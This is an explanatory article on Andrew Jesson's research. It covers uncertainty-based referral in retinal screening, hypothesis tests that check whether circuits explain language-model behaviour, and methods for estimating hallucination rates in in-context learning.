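# Andrew Jesson on Testing Circuit Hypotheses and Estimating Hallucination and Uncertainty

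## Andrew Jesson's career and the statistical ideas behind the work

Andrew Jesson is a machine-learning researcher who develops statistical procedures for judging when people can rely on a model, or on an explanation of a model. Some of these procedures test claims about circuits, the parts of a language model that supposedly carry out a particular task. Others estimate how often a language model will give answers that do not fit a task it has picked up from examples in its prompt. His earliest work in this area was on identifying when an estimate of a treatment's effect is too uncertain to act on. Jesson took his doctorate at the University of Oxford under Yarin Gal and then worked at Columbia University with the statistician David Blei. He has done nearly all of his research with coauthors.

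### From medical images to language models

Jesson studied electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal, where he took his bachelor's and master's degrees and worked in Tal Arbel's Probabilistic Vision Group, according to *Andrew Jesson*, his profile page at Gal's group, Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML). He was also a program manager and researcher at Imagia, a Montreal company. He ran deep-learning experiments on medical data there from 2016 to 2019, according to The Org's *Andrew Jesson*, a third-party career profile. dblp's *Andrew Jesson* lists several publications on medical images from those years. One, with Arbel, is about marking out brain tumours in three-dimensional scans. Another, with Nicolas Chapados and colleagues, is about training a model on data in which one kind of example vastly outnumbers the other.

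At Oxford, from 2019, Jesson moved from reading images to predicting the effects of decisions. OATML describes Jesson's research focus as "personalized decision-making under uncertainty in causal-effect estimates". In practice, this means using records of past patients to estimate what a treatment would do for a new patient, and working out how wrong the estimate could be if its assumptions fail.

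OATML lists Jesson's doctorate as ending in 2024, but The Org lists it as ending in March 2023 and Jesson as starting as a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia that June. Jesson's work on language models dates from the Columbia years. In July 2025, according to The Org, Jesson joined the technical staff of TensorZero, a start-up that made open-source software for running and improving applications built on language models.

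In June 2026, TensorZero's chief executive, Gabriel Bianconi, replied to a Hacker News post by hek2sch (2026), *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night*, writing that the company had decided to wind the project down. TensorZero's code repositories are now labelled "archive". The record of Jesson's employment ends with TensorZero. Columbia University's *Current Students & Postdocs* lists a current employer for many people who have left Blei's group, but none for Jesson.

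Claudia Shi led *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), and Jesson is the sixth of its eight authors. Jesson and Nicolas Beltran-Velez are joint first authors of *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024). Jesson is also the first of three authors on its follow-up, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2025). Blei is the last author on all three. ML Anthology's *Jesson, Andrew* page also lists Jesson as first author of four causal-inference papers from 2020 to 2022, each with Gal and Uri Shalit among the co-authors. Two, from 2020 and 2021, cover detecting when an estimate of a treatment's effect has failed and allowing for unrecorded causes. The later two cover choosing which patients' outcomes to measure and treatments that come in doses. Jesson has also worked on reinforcement learning and on the design of genomics experiments.

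Jesson has published little besides his papers. In 2020 he and three co-authors wrote a post for the OATML blog about the first of the causal papers. He has also written three posts for TensorZero's company blog, one of them alone, on practical questions such as whether a particular fine-tuning service is worth its price. Readers therefore have to infer his views mostly from joint papers, whose conclusions belong to all their authors.

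### A null hypothesis in a screening clinic

The statistics these papers share are easiest to follow in a small medical example. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness. Specialists grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form), and a grade of 2 or more counts as sight-threatening.

Researchers in Gal's group turned the task of spotting such cases into a benchmark for Bayesian deep learning, which tries to measure reliably how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, and *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) extended it. Jesson is not an author of either paper, and Band and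 colleagues do not list him in their acknowledgements. The public description of the original code, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, credits the group without naming individuals.

Suppose a clinic buys a screening model whose maker promises that it misreads at most one photograph in ten. Specialists check 20 of its diagnoses and find 5 wrong. The maker's promise is the null hypothesis, the statement that a statistical test assumes is true and rejects only if the data would be improbable under it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A model with an error rate of exactly one in ten would make 5 or more errors in 20 diagnoses about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. Many fields reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, and by that convention the clinic rejects the promise.

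The calculation assumes that the maker is telling the truth, so the 0.04 is not the probability that he is. It is also easy to read too much into a high p-value. With four errors instead of five, the p-value would have been 0.13, and the test would not have rejected the maker's promise. But a model that misreads one photograph in five would make four errors or fewer in 20 about 63% of the time, so passing this test is very weak evidence of quality.

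The test's result also depends on the sample size. Six errors in 50 photographs, a rate of 12%, give a p-value of 0.38, while the same rate in 2,000 photographs gives about 0.002. With enough data, a test will reject a promise that is only slightly false. Whether a gap of two percentage points matters to patients is a medical question, which the p-value does not answer. The tests in the circuit paper use the same method to check a claim about part of a language model instead of a maker's promise.

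### Predictions that average over explanations

A doctor needs a probability for the individual patient. Suppose a clinic notices an unfamiliar mark in some photographs, and its doctors consider two explanations equally likely. Either the mark is a sign of disease, and 80% of the people who show it have sight-threatening retinopathy, or it is mostly a harmless blemish, and only 20% do. Three patients with the mark come in. The first two have the disease and the third does not. The probability of these results in this order is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the first explanation and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the second. The first explanation is now four times as probable as the second, so the doctors should assign it a probability of 80% and the second 20%.

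For the fourth patient they need not pick a winner. They weight each explanation's prediction by its current probability, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That 68% chance of disease, with the 32% chance of health, is a posterior predictive distribution: the probabilities that a Bayesian model gives to new data after seeing some data, averaged over the explanations still in play. In symbols,

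$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D),$$

where $D$ is the data so far, $\theta$ is one explanation and $y$ is the new outcome.

In a neural network, an explanation is one setting of all the network's weights. The networks of Filos and colleagues had about 2.5 million weights each, and nobody can sum over every possible setting, so researchers approximate. In Monte Carlo dropout, they switch off a random part of the network, make a prediction, repeat this with a different random part each time (100 times in the retinopathy work) and average the predictions. In a deep ensemble, they train several networks separately and average their predictions. The hallucination papers apply the same idea to language models, with the examples in a prompt as the data $D$.

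The clinic's 68% combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more relevant data. The doctors' doubt about which explanation is right is epistemic, since a few dozen more patients would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in outcomes that remains even when the process producing them is known. If the first explanation is right, one in five patients with the mark will still be healthy, and the doctors won't be able to tell from the mark which ones.

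Band and colleagues separate the two with entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y \mid \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 0.90 bits for a prediction of 68%. The aleatoric part is the average of each explanation's entropy, here 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.18 bits are the epistemic part, which measures how much the explanations disagree. As data from more patients comes in, the epistemic part shrinks towards zero, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.72 bits.

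A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Suppose an ensemble gives two photographs an average disease probability of 50%. One is blurred, and every network puts it near 50%. The other comes from a type of camera missing from the training data, and half the networks are nearly sure of disease while the other half are nearly sure of health. More training images from that camera could resolve the second case but would not help with the first. Band and colleagues use "epistemic" a little more broadly, to include errors from a badly chosen model or from training that ended in a poor solution, which more data may not fix.

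### Deferral

Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's output. To test it, researchers rank the cases by the model's uncertainty, refer the most uncertain share to an expert and measure the model's accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, accuracy rises as the referred share grows. A hospital can then refer the smallest share that reaches a target accuracy, or the largest share that its specialists have time for. In the causal papers, the deferred decision is a treatment recommendation, and accuracy is harder to check because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment.

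Filos and colleagues trained their networks on a public set of about 35,000 retinal photographs and tested them on 53,576 more. They ranked cases by total uncertainty. The table gives percentage accuracy on the photographs left for the model to classify.

| How the cases for referral were chosen | None referred | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| By a single network's own output probability | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
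| By Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| By an ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |

The second and third rows make the most direct comparison, because Filos and colleagues used the same trained networks for both and changed only how they made predictions and measured uncertainty. The output of a single network reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, and averaging over many dropout samples adds epistemic uncertainty. At 50% referral, this averaging raised accuracy by about five points.

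Among 1,000 patients, Monte Carlo dropout without referral leaves 155 wrong diagnoses. If specialists never err, sending them a random half of the patients would cut the number to 76, because the model then judges fewer people. Sending them the half the model is most uncertain about would cut it to about 44. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the specialists' work, and the uncertainty estimates account for the drop from 76 to 44.

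High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because only 19.2% of the test photographs show sight-threatening disease. A program that called every eye healthy would be 80.8% accurate. The benchmark therefore also uses the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The AUC for Monte Carlo dropout rose from 82.1% with no referral to 87.8% with half of the cases referred, so the gain does not come from the large share of healthy eyes.

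All this assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. Band and colleagues used a larger network and tested two situations in which that assumption fails. In the first, they trained models on cases no worse than moderate and tested them on severe ones. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining cases once about half had been referred to an expert. A single ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach that accuracy. Several other Bayesian methods did worse than the ordinary network, so adding an epistemic term does not guarantee better referrals.

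In the second test, the models trained on American photographs and were evaluated on Indian ones, which came from different equipment and a different population. For most methods, the AUC now fell as referral increased. Monte Carlo dropout dropped from 94.0% with no referral to 87.4% at 50% referral and 65.3% at 70%. Mean-field variational inference, which learns a spread of values for each weight, was an exception, with AUCs of 91.4%, 93.8% and 93.0% at the same levels. Band and colleagues conclude that referral by uncertainty actively hurt most models on the Indian data. The effect on accuracy was milder, since Monte Carlo dropout still gained 1.3 points at 50% referral, compared with 6.5 on the American photographs. A hospital that made only the usual check, the AUC before any referral, would have thought the Monte Carlo dropout model safe to use, because it scored 94.0% on the Indian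 photographs and 91.4% on the American ones.

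## How to test whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the parts of a neural network to try to explain how it computes its answers. Many of them rely on the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a language model carries out each of its abilities mainly through a small subnetwork, or circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into five statistical tests and applies them to six circuits that other researchers had described.

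### Running one part of a model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Shi and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one is an input to the other. A circuit is a set of edges that links the input text to the output logits, and the remaining edges form its complement.

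To test a circuit, researchers need a task and a way to score performance on it. In the greater-than task, the model is given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. The score is the probability the model assigns to numbers above 73 minus the probability it assigns to numbers 73 or below.

A circuit cannot run on its own because its nodes still need inputs along the edges it leaves out. Researchers supply these inputs through ablation. In zero ablation, they set the missing signals to zero. In token replacement, they run the full model on an altered prompt and feed the signals from that run along the missing edges. For example, replacing 1973 with 1901 in a sentence about a war that began in 1973 keeps the sentence's form but removes the war's actual start date.

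Faithfulness is the average gap between the circuit's score and the full model's score. With $M$ for the model, $C$ for the circuit and $s$ for the score on a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, Shi and colleagues use

$$F(M, C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(s(M(x), y) - s(C(x), y))^2\,\big].$$

A lower faithfulness score means a more faithful circuit, but the score means little without something to compare it with. In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported a score of 0.2 for a circuit they described in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether 0.2 was good.

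### Three strict tests

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis, with a p-value below 0.05, and passes otherwise.

**Equivalence.** If the circuit does the task as well as the full model, each should outscore the other on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \Big|\,P\big(s(C(x), y) > s(M(x), y)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big| < 0.1,$$

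so the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. Only the direction of each difference counts, not its size. A circuit that always scored a hair below the model would fail, and one that was often far off, but equally often in both directions, would pass.

To test independence, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and run its complement, the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the complement's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, knowing which prompts the full model handles well would not help predict which ones the complement handles well. The researchers measure the dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that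 show a stronger dependence than the real pairing.

**Minimality.** A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time and record how much the circuit's score changes on average. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure the change from removing one of its edges. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge in over 90% of comparisons. If the test rejects this for even one edge, the circuit fails. Testing hundreds of edges creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm, so they divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges tested.

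### Two tests against random circuits

An imperfect circuit could still be much better than an arbitrary piece of the model. The two flexible tests check for this by comparing the candidate with random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate is unremarkable, so the candidate passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis.

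For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the candidate $C^*$ is more faithful than a random circuit $C^r$ at most 90% of the time:

$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\big) \le q^*, \qquad q^* = 0.9.$$

Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and count how many the candidate beats. If the candidate truly beat exactly 90% of all random circuits, it would beat 95 or more of the 100 about 5.8% of the time and 96 or more about 2.4% of the time. To pass at the 0.05 level, it therefore has to beat at least 96. With only 100 draws, even a circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would fall short 56% of the time.

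The test for partial necessity makes the same comparison, but with the circuits removed. The null hypothesis is that, at most 90% of the time, knocking out the candidate reduces faithfulness more than knocking out a random circuit does. The random circuits can be drawn from the candidate's complement or from the whole model, though circuits drawn from the whole model may share edges with the candidate.

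### Results for six circuits

Two of the six circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer (the usual design for language models), so researchers know exactly which parts of the model carry out the program. One program reverses a sequence and the other tracks the proportion of x's in a sequence.

Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated patterns, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. Both come from toy models with only a few layers. The greater-than circuit and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues described come from GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk,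 John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

| Circuit | Equivalence: prompts on which the circuit outscores the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (synthetic) | Pass (identical scores) | 1.000, pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (synthetic) | Pass (identical scores) | 1.000, pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3%, fail | 0.669, pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10%, fail | 0.01, fail | Reported both ways |
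| Greater-than | 7%, fail | 0.000, fail | Fail |
| IOI | 24%, fail | 0.01, fail | Fail |

Both synthetic circuits pass all three strict tests, the induction circuit passes two, and the greater-than and IOI circuits pass none. The synthetic circuits count as passing the equivalence test because of their design. Their scores are identical to the full model's, so they never outscore it and would fail if the test's formula were applied literally. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the equivalence test cannot be applied to the synthetic circuits.

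Failing the equivalence test can also exaggerate how much a circuit differs from the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts. The circuit usually chooses the right name but by a different margin than the model does, which counts against it in the equivalence test.

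The minimality failures matter more in practice. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's roughly 235 edges without making it less faithful, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's 963 edges with little effect. So more than 100 edges in the greater-than circuit and nearly 200 in the IOI circuit contribute almost nothing to the explanation.

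All four discovered circuits do better on sufficiency. The greater-than and IOI circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of it. The larger figure is less impressive than it looks, because a big circuit is easy to break. If every edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all 24 edges of the docstring circuit about 8% of the time and all 963 edges of the IOI circuit practically never. (The actual procedure adds whole paths, so these odds are only a rough guide.)

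In the test of partial necessity, knocking out each of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits from the rest of the model. When the comparison used random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed and the other three passed.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger and found that, for the greater-than and IOI tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This odd result occurred with token replacement but not with zero ablation.

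The likely reason is that replacing every signal makes the model answer the altered prompt. Suppose the original sentence mentions 1912 and the altered one 1901. Most years after 1901 are also after 1912, so the model still scores well. If researchers replace only the circuit's signals, some nodes receive information about 1901 and others about 1912. This mixture never occurs in normal use, and it can move the output further from the original than a coherent answer to the altered prompt would be. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough evidence to judge a circuit, especially under token replacement.

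### Errors in the paper and limits of the tests

The paper contains two inconsistencies, both still in the version that Shi and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. According to the caption of the main results table, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis, but a circuit passes the strict tests when the null hypothesis is not rejected. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis in any ordinary test, so the caption must be the wrong way round.

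The other inconsistency concerns the docstring circuit. It passes the minimality test according to the main text and the table, but according to the appendix, only the induction and synthetic circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones. If the appendix is correct, the docstring circuit fails every strict test, as the greater-than and IOI circuits do.

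Changes to the code may have caused the mismatch. The researchers released their tests as a software package, circuitry, which can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. According to a note in the package's code repository, blei-lab's *Circuitry*, some results changed between an earlier workshop paper and the NeurIPS version because the researchers had rewritten the software and changed how they counted edges. The note does not mention the docstring result.

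A deeper problem is that passing a strict test is weak evidence when there is little data, as with the clinic's screening model. With 20 prompts, a circuit that outscored the model on only 4 would still pass the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.051. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

This matters most for the induction circuit, the only discovered circuit to pass the independence test. Its dataset has 40 sequences of text, so if each counts as one observation, the test could easily have missed a weak dependence. A failed test is firmer evidence that a circuit is not ideal, but it doesn't show that the circuit falls far short.

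The test results also apply only to the chosen data and ablation method. Shi and colleagues kept the original experimental settings for each circuit, and they warn that circuits are not robust when those settings change. A good average score can also hide prompts on which the circuit does badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, and found that the IOI and docstring circuits behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from the circuits' own tasks.

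### How the tests differ from earlier criteria

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A complete circuit leaves out nothing that matters. To check this, they knocked out the same parts of the circuit and the full model and compared the results. To check minimality, for each node they looked for a set of other nodes whose removal would make it important. Both checks involve searching through many subsets of the circuit. The five tests need no such search, and random circuits give the scores a reference point that the earlier criteria lacked.

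Without the search, Shi and colleagues' test can give the wrong result when two edges do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing because the other takes over, so the test would classify both as unnecessary even if removing both would break the circuit. Wang and colleagues' criterion can detect this, since a search would find that each edge becomes important once the other is removed.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal". One of the stronger ones requires that no single component and no combination of components can be removed safely. Checking every combination is feasible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports exhaustive checks on 19 such circuits, covering 5,952 combinations of edges. In the worst case, an automated method had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

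### Later work and larger models

Several later studies show that test results depend heavily on the choice of ablation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 67 attention heads that supposedly let a model answer a query from the examples in its prompt. The full model favoured the right answer by 1.13 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability. The paper reports that when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads at the query with their averages over natural text, this advantage became a deficit of about 0.8 nats or more.

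The sufficiency test ranks circuits by faithfulness, and Geng and colleagues tested whether such rankings are reliable. They edited published circuits to produce rivals of the same size, then checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts. For the greater-than circuit and its edited versions, the ranking was wrong in 1.7% of comparisons when they filled the missing edges with signals from other prompts, and in 55.6% when they used zeros. They also used ablated circuits to determine the correct ranking, so that standard is not neutral, but a gap this large makes it risky to rely on a single ablation method.

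A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. Passing a test of sufficiency therefore cannot establish that a circuit is the only explanation.

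The problem may be less severe in some language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers five models that differ only in their random starting point, each with 144 attention heads. In each model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough to control the behaviour under study. This result applies to pairs of whole heads, so dividing the same models into smaller parts could still allow several explanations.

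The tests also assume that each task has one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises circuit-finding methods for the same assumption, because they average over all of a task's examples as though the model handled every one in the same way. If a model handles two kinds of prompt differently, the resulting circuit may not describe how it handles either kind.

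Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising the model instead, for example by scrambling its weights, and running the same discovery method on it. If the method finds equally convincing explanations in scrambled networks, its success in the real one means little. This checks the discovery method itself, which the five tests do not. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers decide when to stop by watching the results come in.

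Nobody appears to have published results from all five tests on models much larger than GPT-2 small. The nearest equivalent is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which cites Shi and colleagues and covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading commercial systems. For six tasks, it compares the effect of removing a circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers with the effect of removing a random set of the same size and composition. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage, much as in the partial necessity test.

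They then removed the circuits belonging to other tasks. With the more common of their two discovery methods, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage, on average, than removing the circuits of the other five tasks. All of the circuits shared many of the same MLP layers. A circuit can therefore easily beat random circuits by containing parts that the model needs for almost everything. Researchers could check for this within the partial necessity test by drawing the comparison circuits from other tasks instead of at random.

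## How to estimate how often a language model will hallucinate

Testing a circuit requires access to a model's internal connections. The method in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses only the text a model generates and the probability it gives each answer. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model uses worked examples in its prompt to answer a new query, without retraining.

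### Answers that do not fit the task

Jesson and colleagues open with a prompt containing four news snippets labelled Sports, Science, World and Business, followed by an unlabelled snippet about the defeat of two British canoeists. They sampled 24 labels for the last snippet from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Eighteen were "Sports". The other six were "Olympics" (three times), "Athletics", "Entertainment" and "Other". The researchers count all six as hallucinations, a rate of 25%.

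"Olympics" may well describe the story accurately, but it is wrong here because the examples call for a broad news category. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" differently, to mean a confident and plausible falsehood. They trace such falsehoods to facts that appear rarely in training data and to benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. By their definition, "Olympics" would not be a hallucination, but an invented birthday for a real person would be.

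Jesson and colleagues define hallucination in terms of a mechanism, the unknown rule that generates the examples and the acceptable answers. For each query, the mechanism gives every possible answer a probability. The researchers choose a number ε, and the least probable answers, which together have a probability of at most ε, count as hallucinations. For instance, when the task is to predict a number with bell-shaped noise and ε = 0.05, any answer outside the central 95% of the distribution is a hallucination.

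### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A few examples rarely show for certain which mechanism produced them. In the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, the examples are data and the possible mechanisms are competing explanations for them. The model's probabilities for the next answer are then a posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all the mechanisms that could have produced the prompt.

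A language model contains no list of mechanisms, and its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If the order of the examples does not matter (that is, if they are exchangeable), Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that some set of mechanisms could account for them. Jesson and colleagues assume that a trained model's predictions match the Bayesian average, which the theorem does not guarantee.

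The true hallucination rate is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is a hallucination under the mechanism that actually holds. Since a user does not know which one holds, Jesson and colleagues average over the candidates. The result is the posterior hallucination rate (PHR):

$$\text{PHR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f \mid D)}\Big[\,P_{y \sim p(y \mid x, D)}\big(y \notin A_\epsilon(f, x)\big)\Big],$$

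where $D$ is the set of examples, $f$ is a mechanism and $A_\epsilon(f, x)$ is the set of answers to query $x$ that $f$ makes acceptable.

Suppose two mechanisms are possible given the canoeing prompt. One uses broad categories and accepts only "Sports", and the other uses narrow topics and accepts only "Olympics". Given the prompt, the first is 90% likely and the second 10%, so the model answers "Sports" 90% of the time and "Olympics" 10% of the time. The true hallucination rate is 0.10 if the broad categories are right and 0.90 if the narrow topics are right. The PHR is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18.

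The PHR is an average and here equals neither of the possible true rates. In this simple case it is also the probability that two independently sampled answers differ. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have a PHR of zero.

### Using invented examples in place of a mechanism

The formula requires random draws from the mechanisms that fit the prompt, which a language model cannot supply directly. Jesson and colleagues replace each draw with a longer prompt that the model writes itself:

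1. The model continues the prompt with new examples of its own, both queries and labels. Each new example becomes part of the prompt for the next.
2. The algorithm samples answers to the user's query from this extended prompt and finds the probability below which the least likely share ε of them fall. This is the cut-off.
3. It samples answers from the original prompt and counts how many have a probability below the cut-off under the extended prompt.
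4. It repeats the process with fresh continuations and averages the results.

In the canoeing case, one continuation might add snippets labelled "Business" and "World", which would make "Olympics" improbable. Another might add "Tennis" and "Elections", which would make "Sports" improbable.

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 justifies replacing the mechanism with a long list of generated examples. Under general conditions, as examples from one mechanism accumulate, the average of a quantity over the mechanisms that remain plausible converges to its value under the mechanism that produced them. An endless list of examples therefore carries the same information as the mechanism, and generating such a list is equivalent to drawing a mechanism at random. The result is approximate because a model can only generate a finite list. Sampling error and any mismatch between the model and the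 Bayesian average make it less accurate.

### Results on curves and on text

The researchers first tested the method on a task where they could calculate the true rate. They trained a network similar in design to Llama 2 on thousands of noisy random curves, then gave it points from 200 new curves as examples. With few examples, the PHR closely matched the true rate. Both rates fell as the number of examples grew, but the PHR increasingly underestimated the true rate.

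Jesson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the network only approximates the ideal predictions and because the PHR and the true rate are different quantities. The second reason explains why the two differ on individual curves, but it should not produce a consistent gap. The PHR is the average of the true rate over the possible mechanisms, so if the network's predictions were exact, the two would agree on average over many random curves.

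The researchers support their second reason with an experiment on straight lines and cubic curves, where they could calculate the exact PHR, and the estimates came close to it. But the published comparisons use prompts of one, two and eight examples, and the underestimation was worst with long prompts.

They then tested Llama-2-7B on six text-classification tasks, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt. Each estimate used 10 continuations of five invented examples. The true mechanism is unknown for these tasks, so they compared the PHR with two substitutes.

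The first substitute, the model hallucination rate, comes from extending the prompt with real examples instead of invented ones. With ε = 0.05, the PHR tracked this rate on all six tasks. Both figures depend on the same model, so the match suggests that invented examples affect the model's answers much as real ones do, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

The other substitute is the error rate, the share of sampled answers that differ from the dataset's label. Here the researchers set ε to 0.75. Suppose an extended prompt gives "Sports" a probability of 80%, "Olympics" 17% and "Other" 3%. With ε = 0.05, only "Other" counts as a hallucination. With ε = 0.75, "Olympics" does too, which suits a task where each query has one right label. A user therefore has to know the kind of task before choosing ε.

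| Task | Llama-2-7B: does the PHR track the error rate? | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (is a film review positive?) | Yes | Yes |
| Subjectivity (opinion or plot summary?) | Yes | Yes |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | Yes | Yes |
| Medical QP (do two medical questions mean the same?) | No, model near guessing | Yes, though model near guessing |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | No, model near guessing | Yes |
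| WNLI (the same, with ambiguous pronouns) | No, model near guessing | No, model near guessing |

Jesson and colleagues say they were surprised by the Medical QP result for Gemma-2 9B, a Google model from 2024. They had expected the PHR to fail wherever a model does little better than chance.

### Missing examples and missing ability

They expected this because the PHR measures only errors caused by too little context. Suppose the right label in the two-mechanism case were "Water sports", which neither mechanism allows. Every answer would be wrong, but the PHR would still be 0.18.

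Jesson and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data contained no calculus. It might answer "17" or "Dua Lipa" when asked for an integral, and no number of worked examples would help. They distinguish "special" epistemic uncertainty, which more examples could remove, from "general" epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lacking the ability. The PHR estimates only the special kind, so a low value is reassuring only if the user already knows that the model can do the task.

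### A p-value for whether the model can do the task

*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) addresses the missing-ability problem with the generative predictive p-value. It scores whether real examples held out of the prompt look like data the model would generate.

The model extends the prompt with invented examples, as before, and then generates a separate set of examples from the extended prompt. A discrepancy function measures how improbable the model finds a set of examples, as the average negative log-probability per token. The researchers compare the generated set with the held-out one and repeat this $M$ times:

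$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big\{\,g(\text{generated}_i) \ge g(\text{held-out})\,\big\}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the held-out examples came from the model. A $\hat{p}$ of 0.02 would mean that the generated examples were at least as improbable as the held-out ones in only 2% of rounds. If $\hat{p}$ falls below a chosen threshold α, the user concludes that the model cannot do the task.

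The discrepancy function has two versions. The negative log marginal likelihood (NLML) scores examples under the original prompt. It needs no invented extension, so it takes less compute, and it is less likely to reject a task that the model can do. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores examples under the extended prompt and misses fewer tasks that the model cannot do. The NLL with α = 0.05 was generally more accurate than the NLML at any threshold the researchers tried.

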